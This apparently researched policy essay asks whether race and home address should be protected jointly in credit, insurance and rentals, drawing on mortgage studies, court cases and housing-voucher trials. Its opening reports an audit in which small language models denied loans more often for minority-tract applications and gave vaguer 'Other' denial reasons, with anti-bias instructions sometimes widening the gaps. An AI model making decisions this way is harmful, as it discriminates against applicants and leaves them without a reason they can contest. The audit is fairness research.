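| Model | Comparisons with significantly more denials for minority tracts | Example, minority tract against white tract |
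|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 of 15 | 54.7% against 34.0% denied (Hispanic tracts, New York) |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 13 of 15 | 50.4% against 37.3% (Hispanic tracts, New York) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11 of 15 | 68.7% against 62.5% (Black tracts, New York) |
| Mistral-7B | 2 of 15 | 49.8% against 47.5% (Black tracts, Illinois) |

Instructions against using tract characteristics did not consistently shrink the gaps, and in some cases the gaps grew. One instruction stated that the minority percentage and other tract characteristics must not influence the decision. Another told the model to act as a fair lending examiner and described such influence as illegal proxy discrimination. With these instructions, the models' use of "Other" as a denial reason also became more skewed toward minority-tract applications, which leaves an applicant with nothing specific to contest or fix.

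Agarwal and colleagues did not test deleting the two tract figures, but in this design doing so would make the two versions identical. Because the models were set to always give the same answer to the same text, the measured gap would then be zero. So deletion works better than telling the models to ignore the figures, at least for this kind of gap. It would not guarantee equal approval rates for real applicants from Black and white neighborhoods, whose finances often differ.

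Removing location is also harder in practice than in this experiment, which described the neighborhood in two labeled fields. In a borrower's full file, the address may also appear on pay slips, bank statements and tax forms, and a language model reading the file may have learned a good deal about the neighborhood from its training text. The experiment supplied racial percentages directly, so it does not show how models respond to a zip code or street name alone. There seem to be no comparable tests of apartment advice. The four models are also small and much less capable than the best available in late 2026, so the size of the gaps may differ in stronger models.

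A lender that checks only its decisions could miss part of the effect. Mistral-7B approved the two versions at almost the same rate, but when it denied both, it gave more reasons for denying the minority-tract version in 12 of the 15 comparisons. An applicant who receives a longer list of problems may take longer to reapply, or give up.

### When removal works

Removing location is most likely to work when the lender has few other inputs and none of them reveals much about place. A lender can check this first by training a model to predict the zip code from the remaining inputs. If the predictions are barely better than chance, deleting the zip code should remove most of its effect. In the store card example, the model would be right 90 percent of the time, a clear warning that deletion may not work. The check requires no data on race, so a card issuer could run it without asking applicants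 anything new.

Removing location also works for simple rules that people apply. Suppose a landlord accepts anyone whose income is three times the rent, except people who live in South. If the landlord drops the exception, every South applicant with enough income qualifies. A person working from a short list of criteria will not infer the zip code from eleven weak clues. Any gap that remains comes from the income rule, which someone can examine separately.

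Removing location may not narrow racial gaps if landlords respond by guessing at what they can no longer see. Research on "ban the box" laws, which stop employers from asking about criminal records on an initial application, points to this risk. According to the lecture slides *Economics, Discrimination and Inequality*, Agan and Starr (2018) found that employers who could no longer ask tended to treat Black applicants as one group, which disadvantaged those without a record. Applicants with a record received more callbacks.

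Hiding an address can have the same effect if the landlord sees applicants' race and is willing to break the law. Suppose the default rates in the North and South example are rates of missed rent, and the landlord accepts anyone whose expected rate is below 8.5 percent. With both race and zip code, the landlord accepts all of group A and the B applicants from North, whose rate is 8 percent. Without the zip code, the landlord has only the group averages, 4.4 percent for A and 9.6 percent for B, and refuses everyone in group B, so the group's acceptance rate falls from 20 percent to zero.

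## Whether neighborhoods are treated unequally beyond race and risk

A landlord who refuses everyone in group B breaks existing race discrimination law, wherever the applicants live. Protecting location as well adds protection only if lenders and landlords treat some places worse than applicants' race and risk explain. Economists have looked for such treatment in mortgage lending since the 1970s.

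### The standard test

Comparing denial rates across neighborhoods can suggest redlining where there is none. Suppose a mortgage lender denies 10 percent of applicants from group A and 20 percent from group B, whether the house is in North or South. If 80 percent of applicants in North belong to group A and 80 percent in South belong to group B, the lender denies 12 percent of applications in North and 18 percent in South. Someone who compared only these two rates would report a 6-percentage-point penalty on South, even though the lender treated applicants from each group the same in both neighborhoods.

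The usual remedy is a regression, which estimates how much each factor adds to the chance of denial when the others stay the same:

chance of denial = a + b × applicant's race + c × neighborhood's racial composition + d × risk

Here b measures worse treatment of minority applicants, and c measures worse treatment of minority neighborhoods, whoever applies. In the example, b is 10 points and c is zero. A positive c would mean that lenders reject white buyers in minority neighborhoods more often than similar white buyers elsewhere. The law already forbids lenders to avoid an area because of its residents' race, as *Laufman* shows, but a rejected applicant has to prove that the residents' race was the reason. Joint protection would remove that burden, so the case for joint protection depends partly on the size of c.

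Missing data on risk can bias the estimate of c. If applicants in South have smaller savings and the analyst has no record of savings, c will include the effect of that difference, much as the zip code picked up the effect of family wealth in the blind model. Controlling for too many factors can also mislead. If lenders' past refusals have lowered house prices in South, an analyst who counts falling prices as a risk will conclude that today's refusals have nothing to do with redlining.

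The regression also covers only people who applied. If buyers in South expect to be refused, perhaps only the strongest will apply, and South's denial rate will look normal. Some applicants then drop out before the lender decides. *Racial Disparities in the Mortgage Application Process* (Meehan and Park, 2025) studies more than 37 million applications from 2018 to 2024 and distinguishes four ways an application can end without a loan. A regression of denials covers only one of these, because applicants may also leave the file incomplete, withdraw, or turn down an approved loan.

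### From loan counts to the Boston data

Early researchers could not run this test, because the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act at first required lenders to report only the loans they made. Few loans in a neighborhood could mean that lenders refused to lend or that residents did not want to borrow. Holmes and Horvitz (1994), in *Mortgage Redlining*, tried to determine whether differences in risk and demand could explain the uneven flow of credit. They used public foreclosure records to measure risk in Houston neighborhoods. Ross and Tootell (2000), in *Redlining, the Community Reinvestment Act, and Private Mortgage Insurance*, point out that this was feasible only because Houston had gone through extreme price swings and unusually high default rates. Even with a good measure of risk, researchers who study loan flows have to infer demand, because their data do not include refused applications.

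Congress amended the Act in 1989, and from 1990 lenders had to report denied applications and each applicant's race and income. The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston then collected 38 more facts from lenders' files, including credit histories, debts and appraisals. These covered every item that loan officers and underwriters said was important to their decisions. *Redlining in Boston* (Tootell, 1996) used these records to separate the effect of the applicant's race from that of the neighborhood's racial makeup. It defined a minority tract as one where more than 30 percent of residents were Black or Hispanic.

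| Location of the property | White applicants denied | Black and Hispanic applicants denied |
|---|---|---|
| White tract | 220 of 2,185 (10%) | 97 of 396 (24%) |
| Minority tract | 10 of 58 (17%) | 95 of 286 (33%) |

Both groups did worse in minority tracts, as one would expect if lenders were redlining. The effects of race and location could be separated because more than half of the minority applicants wanted to buy in white tracts. In a more segregated set of applications, race and location would have overlapped too much to separate them.

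The estimated penalty on minority tracts depended heavily on what else the regression included:

| Information in the regression | Extra denials in minority tracts | Extra denials for minority applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant's race and a few basic facts, such as loan size relative to income | 8 points | 15 points |
| Full risk data, without applicant's race | 6 points | Not estimated |
| Full risk data and applicant's race | 2 points, not statistically significant | 7 points |

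When the regression includes only the basic facts, Boston's lenders appear to have penalized both minority applicants and minority tracts. Adding the full risk data halves the racial gap between applicants, and most of the apparent penalty on tracts disappears once the regression includes both risk and race. Tootell concludes that lenders were reluctant to lend to minority applicants wherever they applied, and that minority neighborhoods looked redlined mainly because of who lived there. Moving the 30 percent threshold did not change this. There was also no evidence that lenders steered minority buyers toward minority areas by treating them more leniently there.

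The result is good evidence against a large penalty on minority tracts, but weaker evidence against a moderate one. The margin of error around the 2-point estimate runs from a slight advantage for minority tracts to a penalty of about 6 points. Only 58 white applicants in the sample wanted to buy in minority tracts, and lenders denied 10 of them, so a few different decisions would have changed the denial rate noticeably.

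### Private mortgage insurance

A lender can also make borrowing harder in a neighborhood without denying more loans there. Private mortgage insurance, which the borrower pays for, protects the lender if the borrower defaults. Lenders usually require it when the down payment is below 20 percent of the home's value. If the insurer rejects an applicant, the lender almost always does too.

Tootell found that Boston lenders were more likely to require insurance in minority tracts, even after accounting for the borrower's finances and for conditions such as vacant and boarded-up buildings. The difference was larger among applicants with strong finances, for whom the requirement was simply an extra cost. This is evidence against the innocent explanation that lenders were requiring insurance to give weak applicants a second chance, since strong applicants had less need of one.

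The treatment of insurers' refusals also affects the estimate for denials. The 2-point figure comes from a regression that treats an insurer's refusal as a separate reason for denial. Attributing those refusals to lenders raises the penalty on minority tracts to about 5 points, which just misses the usual standard of statistical significance. Leaving the refusals out of the sample gives an estimate of 3 points, well short of that standard. The penalty on minority tracts therefore seems to have come partly from insurers.

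Ross and Tootell reanalyzed the Boston records, allowing the effect of the neighborhood to differ between insured and uninsured loans. They used 2,763 applications, after dropping those with missing data and those that insurers had refused. They found a substantial penalty for uninsured applications in minority tracts, whatever the applicant's race. By their estimate, an uninsured application with a 10 percent chance of denial in a white tract would have had about a 19 percent chance in a minority tract. They found no such penalty for insured applications.

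Their explanation is that the Community Reinvestment Act encourages banks to lend more in poorer areas but does not require them to judge applications from rich and poor areas by the same standard. A bank can therefore increase its lending in poorer areas by approving insured loans, on which the insurer bears part of the risk, while remaining strict about uninsured ones. The earlier regression averaged the two kinds of loan, which could easily hide the penalty.

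It is unclear whether lenders were reacting to race or to poverty. Most minority tracts in Boston were also low-income, meaning that their median household income was below $32,000. When the regression included both characteristics, being in a low-income tract still raised a 10 percent chance of denial to about 17 percent, while the effect of racial composition shrank by more than half and lost its statistical significance. But when the income limit was $39,000, racial composition mattered but income did not. Ross and Tootell say they cannot settle the question, though they consider the lower limit more relevant to the Act.

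The remedy that would help depends on which tracts, if any, lenders avoid. If they avoided minority tracts, protecting location only where it tracks race would address the problem. If they avoided poor tracts regardless of racial makeup, that rule would leave some of the people harmed unprotected, and only a ban on location or the literal version of joint protection would cover them all.

These results may also have little bearing on lending today. In 1990, about half of the Boston applicants with down payments between 5 and 20 percent did not apply for insurance, which gave the researchers a useful comparison. Lenders have since standardized their insurance rules and adopted underwriting software. They can also charge more for riskier loans instead of refusing them, so a penalty on neighborhoods could now appear in the price of a loan.

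### Underwriting software and human decisions

Most American mortgage applications now go through underwriting software run by Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac or the Federal Housing Administration. The software is not allowed to consider race or neighborhood. But lenders do not have to follow its recommendation, so a human underwriter could still consider the neighborhood.

*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo 2024) compared the software's recommendations with lenders' decisions on nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019. Lenders denied 18 percent of Black applicants and 8 percent of white applicants. The software did not recommend approval for 14 percent of Black applicants and 5 percent of white applicants, so most of the racial gap would have remained if every lender had followed the software, which did not use race or neighborhood. Black applicants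 had lower credit scores on average (685, compared with 726 for white applicants) and more debt relative to their incomes.

Among applicants with the same software recommendation and similar finances, in the same county and month, lenders denied Black applicants about 2 percentage points more often than white applicants. Some of this gap probably reflects risk that the researchers could not observe. The software, which had more information than the researchers, was 1.5 percentage points less likely to recommend Black applicants than white applicants with matching recorded finances. Lenders that were stricter with white applicants also had larger unexplained racial gaps, which suggests that tough standards on unrecorded factors, such as cash reserves, account for part of the difference. Studies that lacked credit score data have estimated racial gaps of 7 to 10 percentage points.

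Bhutta and colleagues did not estimate the effect of a tract's racial composition, but their results limit how large that effect could be. In the Boston sample, 42 percent of minority applicants and 3 percent of white applicants wanted to buy in minority tracts. If those shares held nationally, a 5-point penalty on every application to buy in a minority tract would alone create a racial gap of about 2 points. An average penalty much larger than 5 points would be hard to reconcile with their findings. A smaller one could still exist, as could a large one at a few lenders.

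*The Role of Race in Mortgage Application Denials*, a paper on the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's website, finds no differences in racial disparities associated with the neighborhood's racial composition after accounting for the applicant's race. This fits the older Boston result, but it seems to concern the gap between applicants of different races. A lender that raised denial rates by 5 percentage points for applicants of every race in minority neighborhoods would leave that gap unchanged.

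Controlling for location could also hide discrimination. In *Measuring Fairness in the U.S. Mortgage Market*, Elzayn, Freyaldenhoven and colleagues (2025) compared Black and white applicants' denial rates and found that the estimated gap varied more than sixfold depending on the controls. Adding the property's county made it smaller. They warn that lenders may discriminate by avoiding certain places, and that this control would treat such avoidance as an acceptable explanation for the gap. The county-by-month comparison in the software study carries the same risk, although it still captures differences between tracts within a county.

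Elzayn and colleagues also tested whether lenders hold Black applicants to a higher standard. If they did, Black borrowers who barely qualified should default less often than their white counterparts. To identify these borderline borrowers, the researchers looked for people who had submitted nearly identical applications to more than one lender and received both an approval and a denial. The borderline Black borrowers defaulted more often, which does not suggest a higher standard. But other measures did suggest one. Among people who had applied more than once and went on to repay, Black applicants were 6 percentage points less likely to have had every application approved.

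Researchers could use the same method to test for redlining by comparing borderline borrowers in minority and white tracts. Lower default rates in minority tracts would suggest that lenders had demanded more of applicants there. But equal or higher default rates would not rule out redlining, because lenders may misjudge risk by place, as they seem to do by race. Elzayn and colleagues found that even a detailed model without race underestimated Black borrowers' risk of default.

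### Appraisals and home values

A regression of denials treats an appraisal as a neutral measure of risk. Ross and Tootell explain that lenders usually compare the loan with the purchase price or the appraised value, whichever is lower. Suppose a buyer agrees to pay $200,000 for a house in South and asks for a loan of $160,000, but the appraiser values the house at $190,000. The loan rises from 80 to 84 percent of the home's value, so the lender may require insurance or refuse. If the appraiser marked the house down because of the neighborhood's racial makeup, the regression will still attribute the refusal to a small down payment. Appraisers could therefore commonly treat neighborhoods unequally without affecting the estimate of c.

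Howell and Korver-Glenn found that neighborhood racial composition mattered more to home values in 2015 than in 1980, which suggests that this possibility should be taken seriously. However, their comparison relies on owners' estimates of their homes' values in census data, so it is better evidence about home prices in different neighborhoods than about how appraisers behave. Valuing homes by recent sales nearby could also preserve an old gap without any new bias, because appraisals would be based on prices that were already low.

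The best-known estimate of the gap comes from Andre Perry, Jonathan Rothwell and David Harshbarger of the Brookings Institution. In 2018 they calculated that homes in majority-Black neighborhoods were worth 23 percent less than similar homes in similar neighborhoods with few or no Black residents, a difference of about $48,000 per home. Critics at the American Enterprise Institute replied that the comparison did not adequately account for residents' incomes and creditworthiness, and that doing so removes most of the gap.

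The critics are right that people with less money bid less for houses, so a price gap does not prove that anyone marked down a house because of race. But controlling for income can also hide an effect of race. If better-off white buyers avoid South because of its residents' race, prices there will fall and the people who buy will tend to be poorer. An analyst who adjusts for income will then attribute to income part of the price drop that the avoidance caused. Controlling for amenities creates the same problem, because shops and services also follow better-off buyers.

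A home may be appraised low because the appraiser misjudged its price or because buyers actually pay less. Only the second gives a lender a financial reason to value the home less, because a low price reduces what the lender could recover after a default, even if prejudice is behind it. Comparing appraisals with contract prices helps to separate the two. Freddie Mac did this in 2021 for purchases over the previous several years and found that appraisals came in below the contract price for 12.5 percent of homes in majority-Black tracts, compared with 7.4 percent in white tracts. Weak demand cannot easily explain the difference, because each home had a willing buyer. Some of it could come from buyers who overpaid, or from a shortage of recent sales for the appraiser to use.

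### Changing only the address

An experiment can avoid many of these problems, because the researcher decides what the lender or landlord learns about the applicant. To separate address from ethnicity, the researcher needs four versions of the same application: a majority name and a minority name, each with a good and a bad address. Suppose the replies are as follows:

| | Good address | Bad address |
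|---|---|---|
| Majority name | 40% get a positive reply | 30% get a positive reply |
| Minority name | 25% get a positive reply | 25% get a positive reply |

Applicants with majority names lose 10 points because of the address, and the others lose nothing. A regression with a single estimate for the effect of place would show a penalty of 5 points, which is wrong for both groups. The French experiments with job applications found a similar pattern. The four-way design would also work for banks, insurers and landlords, whose reasons for caring where someone lives differ from those of employers. It would suit France, where residence is itself a prohibited ground for discrimination.

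The nearest American equivalent is Agarwal and colleagues' audit of language models, which changed only the description of the neighborhood. The applicants' finances were identical, so they cannot explain the extra denials for minority tracts. But the data did not include the applicants' race, so a model may have used the tract's minority share as a proxy for it. Stating the applicant's race in every version, and varying it separately from the neighborhood, would show how much of the penalty comes from the neighborhood itself.

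### Decisions with a separate location effect

For ordinary mortgage approvals, the evidence that lenders penalize neighborhoods for their racial makeup, apart from the applicant's own race, is weak. Most of the penalty in raw data disappears once researchers account for the applicant's race and credit history. Enforcing the existing ban on race discrimination would therefore have addressed most of the unequal treatment that the Boston regressions detected. Protecting location as well would have added comparatively little in approval decisions, except for uninsured loans. Lenders did seem to penalize neighborhoods when deciding on those loans, but they may have been reacting to poverty.

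The case that neighborhoods are treated unequally is stronger for insurance requirements and appraisals than for loan approvals. Boston's lenders required insurance more often in minority tracts, even after allowing for risk, and appraisals fall below the agreed price more often in majority-Black areas. The first finding is more than thirty years old, and the second lacks full controls. Both disadvantages attach to the property, however, so they can also affect white buyers, and a rule that covered only loan approvals would not address them.

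Mortgage results are a poor guide to credit cards and rentals. Mortgage underwriting software may not use neighborhood at all, and lenders know that regulators can inspect their decisions by race and census tract. Card issuers and landlords have more freedom to use an address and seldom have to report the results. In car insurance, the address clearly has its own effect, but we cannot tell from the North Carolina quotes whether that effect goes beyond differences in risk.

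## Whether a home address is something people can change

Saxena and colleagues argue that a zip code is immutable for poor families who cannot leave it, and that American law typically protects immutable traits. They are rejecting, for these families, a defense available to card issuers and landlords who count an address against an applicant, which is that an address, unlike race, is a choice, and anyone who dislikes the consequences can move. Their argument depends on what courts mean by "immutable" and on how many families are really unable to move. The evidence about families supports it better than the case law does.

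### From traits people cannot change to traits they should not have to change

The Supreme Court first treated an immutable trait as an accident of birth. *Frontiero v. Richardson* (1973) concerned military benefits that were more generous to the wives of servicemen than to the husbands of servicewomen. Four justices reasoned that sex, like race, is determined at birth, and that "legal burdens should bear some relationship to individual responsibility."

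*Against Immutability* (Clarke, 2015) traces how the idea of immutability changed. Critics pointed out that the law protects religion, which people can change, but not intelligence, which some say is innate. Lower courts hearing gay rights cases then began to ask whether a trait was so central to a person that nobody should have to give it up.

A home address is hard to classify as either an accident of birth or part of a person's identity. A 19-year-old who applies for a first credit card from a parent's house has that address largely by accident of birth, but most adults have moved at least once. Some people feel that their neighborhood is part of who they are, while others would gladly move.

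Saxena and colleagues rely mainly on the idea that poor families cannot move even if they want to. One obstacle is money, and another is that landlords turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers, federal subsidies that cover part of the rent. A family with a voucher may therefore be unable to move to a better neighborhood even if it can afford the rent there.

### The cases behind the argument

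The definition of immutability that Saxena and colleagues quote comes from *Matter of Acosta*, a 1985 asylum decision by the Board of Immigration Appeals. A Salvadoran taxi driver had fled after receiving death threats, which he blamed on guerrillas who wanted drivers to join work stoppages. US law grants asylum to people who fear persecution because they belong to "a particular social group." The board held that members of such a group must share a trait that they either cannot change or should not have to change because it is so fundamental to their identity or conscience.

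The board ruled against the driver, reasoning that he could have changed jobs. Under a separate requirement, it also suggested that he might have been safe in another city, which makes the decision awkward to cite for the claim that people cannot be expected to move.

Another part of *Acosta* is more helpful to the proposal. The board thought that a shared past experience, such as former military leadership, might qualify as immutable. By that logic, a landlord who checks applicants' past addresses is relying on something they can't change. However, applicants can't change their past missed payments either, and lenders have good reason to ask about them.

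Saxena and colleagues also quote Judge William Norris's concurring opinion in *Watkins v. U.S. Army* (1989), a Ninth Circuit case in which a soldier challenged the Army's refusal to re-enlist him because he was gay. The majority ruled for Watkins on the narrower ground that the Army had let him re-enlist before, even though he had always been open about being gay. It did not decide what counts as immutable.

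Norris would have treated a trait as effectively immutable if changing it involved "great difficulty," such as a major bodily change or a traumatic change of identity. Saxena and colleagues misquote the phrase as "great *physical* difficulty." This weakens their own case, since moving house is seldom physically difficult in that sense, though even the correct wording is a hard standard to meet.

They also attribute to *Acosta* the phrase that people "effectively cannot and should not be required to change" a trait, but it does not appear on the pages they cite. It closely resembles a definition in *The Importance of Immutability in Employment Discrimination Law* by Hoffman (2011), whom they also cite. The word "effectively" matters here because nobody claims that poor families are literally unable to move.

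*Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020) offers even less support, though Saxena and colleagues cite it as an example of courts expanding immutability. The Supreme Court held that firing someone for being gay or transgender violates the federal ban on sex discrimination at work, but it based that holding on the wording of the statute. An employer who fires a man for being attracted to men, but keeps a woman who is also attracted to men, treats the man worse because of his sex. The Court added no protected attribute, and a lender can penalize a South address without considering any attribute on the statutory lists.

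The Supreme Court ruled the other way in the case with the most similar facts, *San Antonio Independent School District v. Rodriguez* (1973). Parents in a poor, mostly Mexican American district challenged Texas's reliance on local property taxes, which left their schools with less money than schools in richer districts. By five votes to four, the Court declined to give residents of poor districts special constitutional protection, calling them a "large, diverse, and amorphous class" with only their place of residence in common. The Court looked for a history of deliberate unequal treatment or political powerlessness, and as Norris noted, its list of relevant factors did not include immutability. Proof that the families could not leave might therefore have made no difference.

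*Rodriguez* limits constitutional claims against governments, but it does not stop a legislature from banning discrimination based on address. Being unable to change one's address may be a reason to pass such a law, but it is not a requirement. The District of Columbia's antidiscrimination code already lists place of residence, as Clarke notes, and so does French law.

### Clarke's objections

Clarke considers immutability a poor reason to protect a trait. The article is about employment, but its main objection also applies to credit and housing: asking whether people chose a trait directs attention to the victims' conduct and away from the decision that harmed them. Claimants then have to prove that they were victims of circumstance, much as people seeking disability benefits have to play down what they can still do. An applicant from South would have to show a court a bank balance and a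 record of failed apartment searches, and saying that they liked the neighborhood could weaken their case.

A defender of immutability could reply that the law should protect only traits that are both unchosen and irrelevant to the decision. Clarke, following the constitutional scholar John Hart Ely, answers that only relevance would then matter. Penalizing a South address that does not help predict repayment is unreasonable even when the applicant could easily move. If the address does help predict repayment, the lender has the same reason to use it whether or not the applicant can move.

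Clarke would instead expand the law to cover widespread biases built into institutions. A man fired for resembling his boss's hated stepfather will probably never face that prejudice again, whereas a woman may face sex discrimination in one workplace after another. For addresses, this test would depend on how many lenders, insurers and landlords penalize the same places. If most of them penalize South, its residents have a good claim to protection, including those who could afford to leave. One landlord's grudge against a street would not be enough. This test justifies Saxena and colleagues' condition, a documented history of discrimination by location, better than immutability does.

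Some people think choice should matter. Clarke cites Richard Thompson Ford, another law professor, who argues that the balance may favor an employer when workers can avoid the harm by changing their behavior. That seems fair when the change takes little money or effort. But in the earlier example, a borrower from South paid $460 on a $10,000 loan and a borrower from North paid $240. Hardly anyone would move house to save $220, so even a wealthy applicant has no sensible way to avoid the extra charge.

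### A joint ground in Canada

Canada's Supreme Court has come closer than any American court to recognizing race and residence as a joint attribute. Section 77(1) of the Indian Act once let members of certain First Nations bands vote in band council elections only if they ordinarily lived on the reserve. John Corbiere and other members of the Batchewana band who lived off the reserve challenged the rule.

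The equality guarantee in Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms names grounds such as race and sex, but courts can add analogous ones. According to the Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Corbiere v. Canada* (2009), Corbiere proposed "aboriginality-residence" as a new ground. The Supreme Court accepted it in 1999 and struck down the voting rule at issue.

The majority reasoned that an analogous ground must be immutable, either actually, like race, or "constructively," like religion. It put aboriginality-residence in the second category because living on or off the reserve was closely tied to a band member's identity, and members who lived elsewhere could return only with great difficulty, if at all.

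*Corbiere* is a close precedent for a joint attribute, because the Court protected residence only in combination with Aboriginal status. The majority also accepted that a ground can cover only part of the population, and compared it to pregnancy. But *Corbiere* dealt with unequal treatment within a group. In the North and South example, the same approach would compare B applicants in South with B applicants in North. It would not help the A applicant in South whom the lender refuses despite a 6 percent risk.

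The majority distinguished band members' decisions about whether to live on a reserve from the ordinary decisions that most Canadians make about where to live, and said that it was not making residence in general a protected ground. The Court applied the same limit in *Siemens v. Manitoba* (2003). A provincial law had removed video gambling machines from the town of Winkler, whose residents had voted against them, and business owners there complained of unequal treatment. The Court held that living in a particular town was not an analogous ground.

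Judges have applied the ground in other disputes involving Indigenous people. In *Ardoch Algonquin First Nation v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2002), reported in the Federal Court Reports, the court ruled that a federal employment program had distinguished between on-reserve and off-reserve communities on this ground.

Even there, the protection has limits. The Centre for First Nations Governance's *Corbiere v. Canada (Minister of Indian and Northern Affairs)* notes the Court's suggestion that a nation's proven right to choose its own leaders would take precedence over the Act's election rules. In *Dickson v. Vuntut Gwitchin First Nation* (2024), the Court found that a Yukon First Nation's requirement that its councillors live on its land infringed the equality right of a citizen who lived in Whitehorse, where her son could get medical care. But it upheld the requirement because another section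 of the Charter protects the collective rights of Indigenous peoples.

The Canadian ruling would do little to help a credit card applicant in an American court. The judges protected a choice about residence that they considered central to people's identity, whereas Saxena and colleagues describe families who want to move but cannot.

### Where poor families move

Poor families can change their zip code, but moving to a different kind of neighborhood is hard. Poor people move more often than others, largely because more of them rent. In 2017, according to the Census Bureau, about 22 percent of people in rented homes had moved within the past year, compared with 5 to 6 percent of people in owner-occupied homes. But some of these moves follow an eviction or a rent increase, and a family that leaves one poor neighborhood often ends up in another. A lender that scores places by their default rates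 may treat the new address no better than the old one.

Most of the 2.2 million families with housing vouchers lived in relatively poor, low-opportunity neighborhoods, according to Columbia University's Teachers College (2019), although vouchers should make it easier to move. Route Fifty's *An Experimental Housing Assistance Program Produces a Striking Result* (2019) explains that these families pay 30 to 40 percent of their income toward rent and utilities, and the voucher covers the rest of the rent.

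Some renters have trouble moving partly because landlords refuse housing vouchers. For a HUD study published in 2018, Urban Institute researchers had callers ask landlords in five places whether they accepted vouchers. Landlords refused 78 percent of the time in Fort Worth, 76 percent in Los Angeles and 67 percent in Philadelphia, but only 31 percent in Newark and 15 percent in Washington, D.C. The law probably explains part of the difference, since Washington forbids such refusals and Texas does not let its cities forbid them, but five places are too few to be sure.

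In the 1990s, the Moving to Opportunity experiment offered housing vouchers by lottery to families in public housing in five large cities. One group could use the vouchers only in low-poverty census tracts. About half of that group moved with the voucher, although every family had volunteered for the experiment. *Creating Moves to Opportunity* (Bergman, Chetty and colleagues, 2024) summarizes later studies, which found that the adults who moved had better mental health and that their children did better economically. The experiment could not easily show whether the families who did not move preferred to stay or had failed to find an apartment.

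### The Seattle trial

Bergman and colleagues designed their own experiment to answer that question. With the housing authorities of Seattle and King County, they studied 712 low-income families who were receiving vouchers and had a child under 15. All the families could use their vouchers anywhere in the area, but the researchers randomly chose some for extra help moving to "high-opportunity" tracts. These were roughly the top third of local tracts by how well children from low-income families had done as adults.

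The help came from "navigators," who worked for a nonprofit and spent about six hours with each family. They explained which areas offered good prospects, prepared rental documents, and dealt with problems in a family's credit history. They also found willing landlords, offered them insurance against damage, and helped families with deposits and application fees.

In the first trial, 53.2 percent of families with this help rented in a high-opportunity tract, compared with 15.4 percent of families with only a voucher. A second trial tested which kinds of help mattered:

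| Trial | Help in addition to the voucher | Increase in moves to high-opportunity tracts |
|---|---|---|
| First | Full program | 37.8 points |
| Second | Information and money | 8.9 points, not statistically significant |
| Second | Information, money and limited search help | 13.8 points |
| Second | Full program | 40.8 points |

Personal help with the search clearly made most of the difference. Landlords' refusals cannot fully explain the low rate among families who got no help, because Seattle already forbade landlords to refuse vouchers and Washington State banned such refusals during the first trial. The researchers' interviews suggest that families had little time to search and had become pessimistic after earlier failures.

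This is strong evidence that barriers keep many families where they are. If the families had preferred their old neighborhoods, a few hours of help would not have changed where so many of them lived. Most also did not regret moving. Three years later, 58.6 percent of the families offered help lived in high-opportunity areas, compared with 22.4 percent of families not offered it.

But the trial also suggests that "immutable" is a poor description of these families' addresses. The program cost $2,670 per family, or about $7,100 for each additional family that moved to a high-opportunity tract, not counting the higher rents that the vouchers then had to cover. A government that can help a family move for that amount might do better to pay for the move than to declare the address unchangeable. It could also do both, since nearly half of the families that received full help still did not move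 to such a tract.

The results also weaken the argument that a home is part of a poor family's identity. Bergman and colleagues conclude that many low-income families have no strong preference for staying in low-opportunity areas. Those families could claim that moving involves "great difficulty," but not that their neighborhood matters to them as much as a religion would.

Families without vouchers face a much harder problem, because a navigator could do little for a family that cannot pay the rent. The average voucher in the trial was worth $1,540 a month, or $18,480 a year. Teachers College put average income among an early group of 274 participating families at about $19,000, so the voucher nearly doubled what they could spend. A typical family had waited about 18 months for it, and most low-income families who qualify for federal rental assistance never receive any.

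### Whom a rule could cover

Low-income renters without a voucher are therefore the least able to leave a poor neighborhood, and those who have a voucher but no help with their search also find it difficult. Some homeowners are stuck too. Suppose an owner still owes $160,000 on the $200,000 house in South from the earlier example. Selling would leave $40,000 before fees, but a lender that finances 80 percent of the price would require $60,000 down for the identical $300,000 house in North. Saxena and colleagues propose a rule for low-income applicants, which would miss this owner if they have a good salary. It would also miss many of the well-paid Black families whom Sharkey found living in disadvantaged neighborhoods.

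A law that protects only some people is not unusual. Hoffman notes that the federal ban on age discrimination in employment covers workers aged 40 and over. But an income limit can have strange results. Under the earlier scoring rule, an applicant needs 40 points and loses 8 for a South address. If the lender must waive that penalty for anyone earning less than $45,000, a South applicant with debts of $1,000 and an income of $44,000 scores 42 and gets the loan. One with the same debts and an income of $46,000 scores 36 and does not, and would have to earn $50,000 to qualify. A regulator could fix this by phasing in the penalty, say by half a point for each $1,000 above the limit, but the rule would then be harder to explain to applicants.

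Protecting only applicants who can prove they are unable to move would be more precise but probably worse, because it would invite long disputes over who qualifies. The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 at first led to such disputes over who counted as disabled. Hoffman cites studies in which plaintiffs won 5 percent of cases or fewer. In 2008 Congress broadened the definition so that courts would spend less time on whether plaintiffs were disabled and more on what employers had done.

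It would be simpler to decide which uses of an address to restrict and then protect everyone. The argument from immutability is weakest for a mortgage to buy a home, because the buyer is choosing the property's location. It is much stronger for a credit card, since moving would cost far more than the card is worth. It is strongest for a rental application, because the applicant is already trying to move, and a landlord who rejects people for living in South helps keep them there, whatever they earn.

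## Whether lenders and landlords can apply joint protection in practice

A lender or landlord can follow the strictest version of joint protection fairly easily by hiding race and address from the person or model that makes the decision, and an examiner can check compliance by swapping addresses on test applications. Detecting whether other information is acting as a proxy for address is much harder, as is complying with a version that requires similar approval rates for every combination of race and location. Both require statistics about small areas, most of which produce few applications.

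### Too few applications from each area

Suppose a lender receives 50,000 applications from 1,000 zip codes and sorts applicants into four racial groups. Combining race with zip code creates 4,000 cells, with an average of 12.5 applications in each. To detect a difference between approval rates of 80 and 70 percent, an auditor needs about 290 applicants from each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 290

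The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5 percent, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real gap of this size at 80 percent. With 12 or 13 applicants per group, the chance of detecting it falls below 10 percent, and an auditor would reliably detect only a gap of about 50 points.

Even a very large bank can have few applications per location. In *Auditing for Spatial Fairness*, Sacharidis, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2023) analyzed 206,418 mortgage decisions that Bank of America made in 2021. The applications came from 50,647 locations, an average of about four each, before any division by race.

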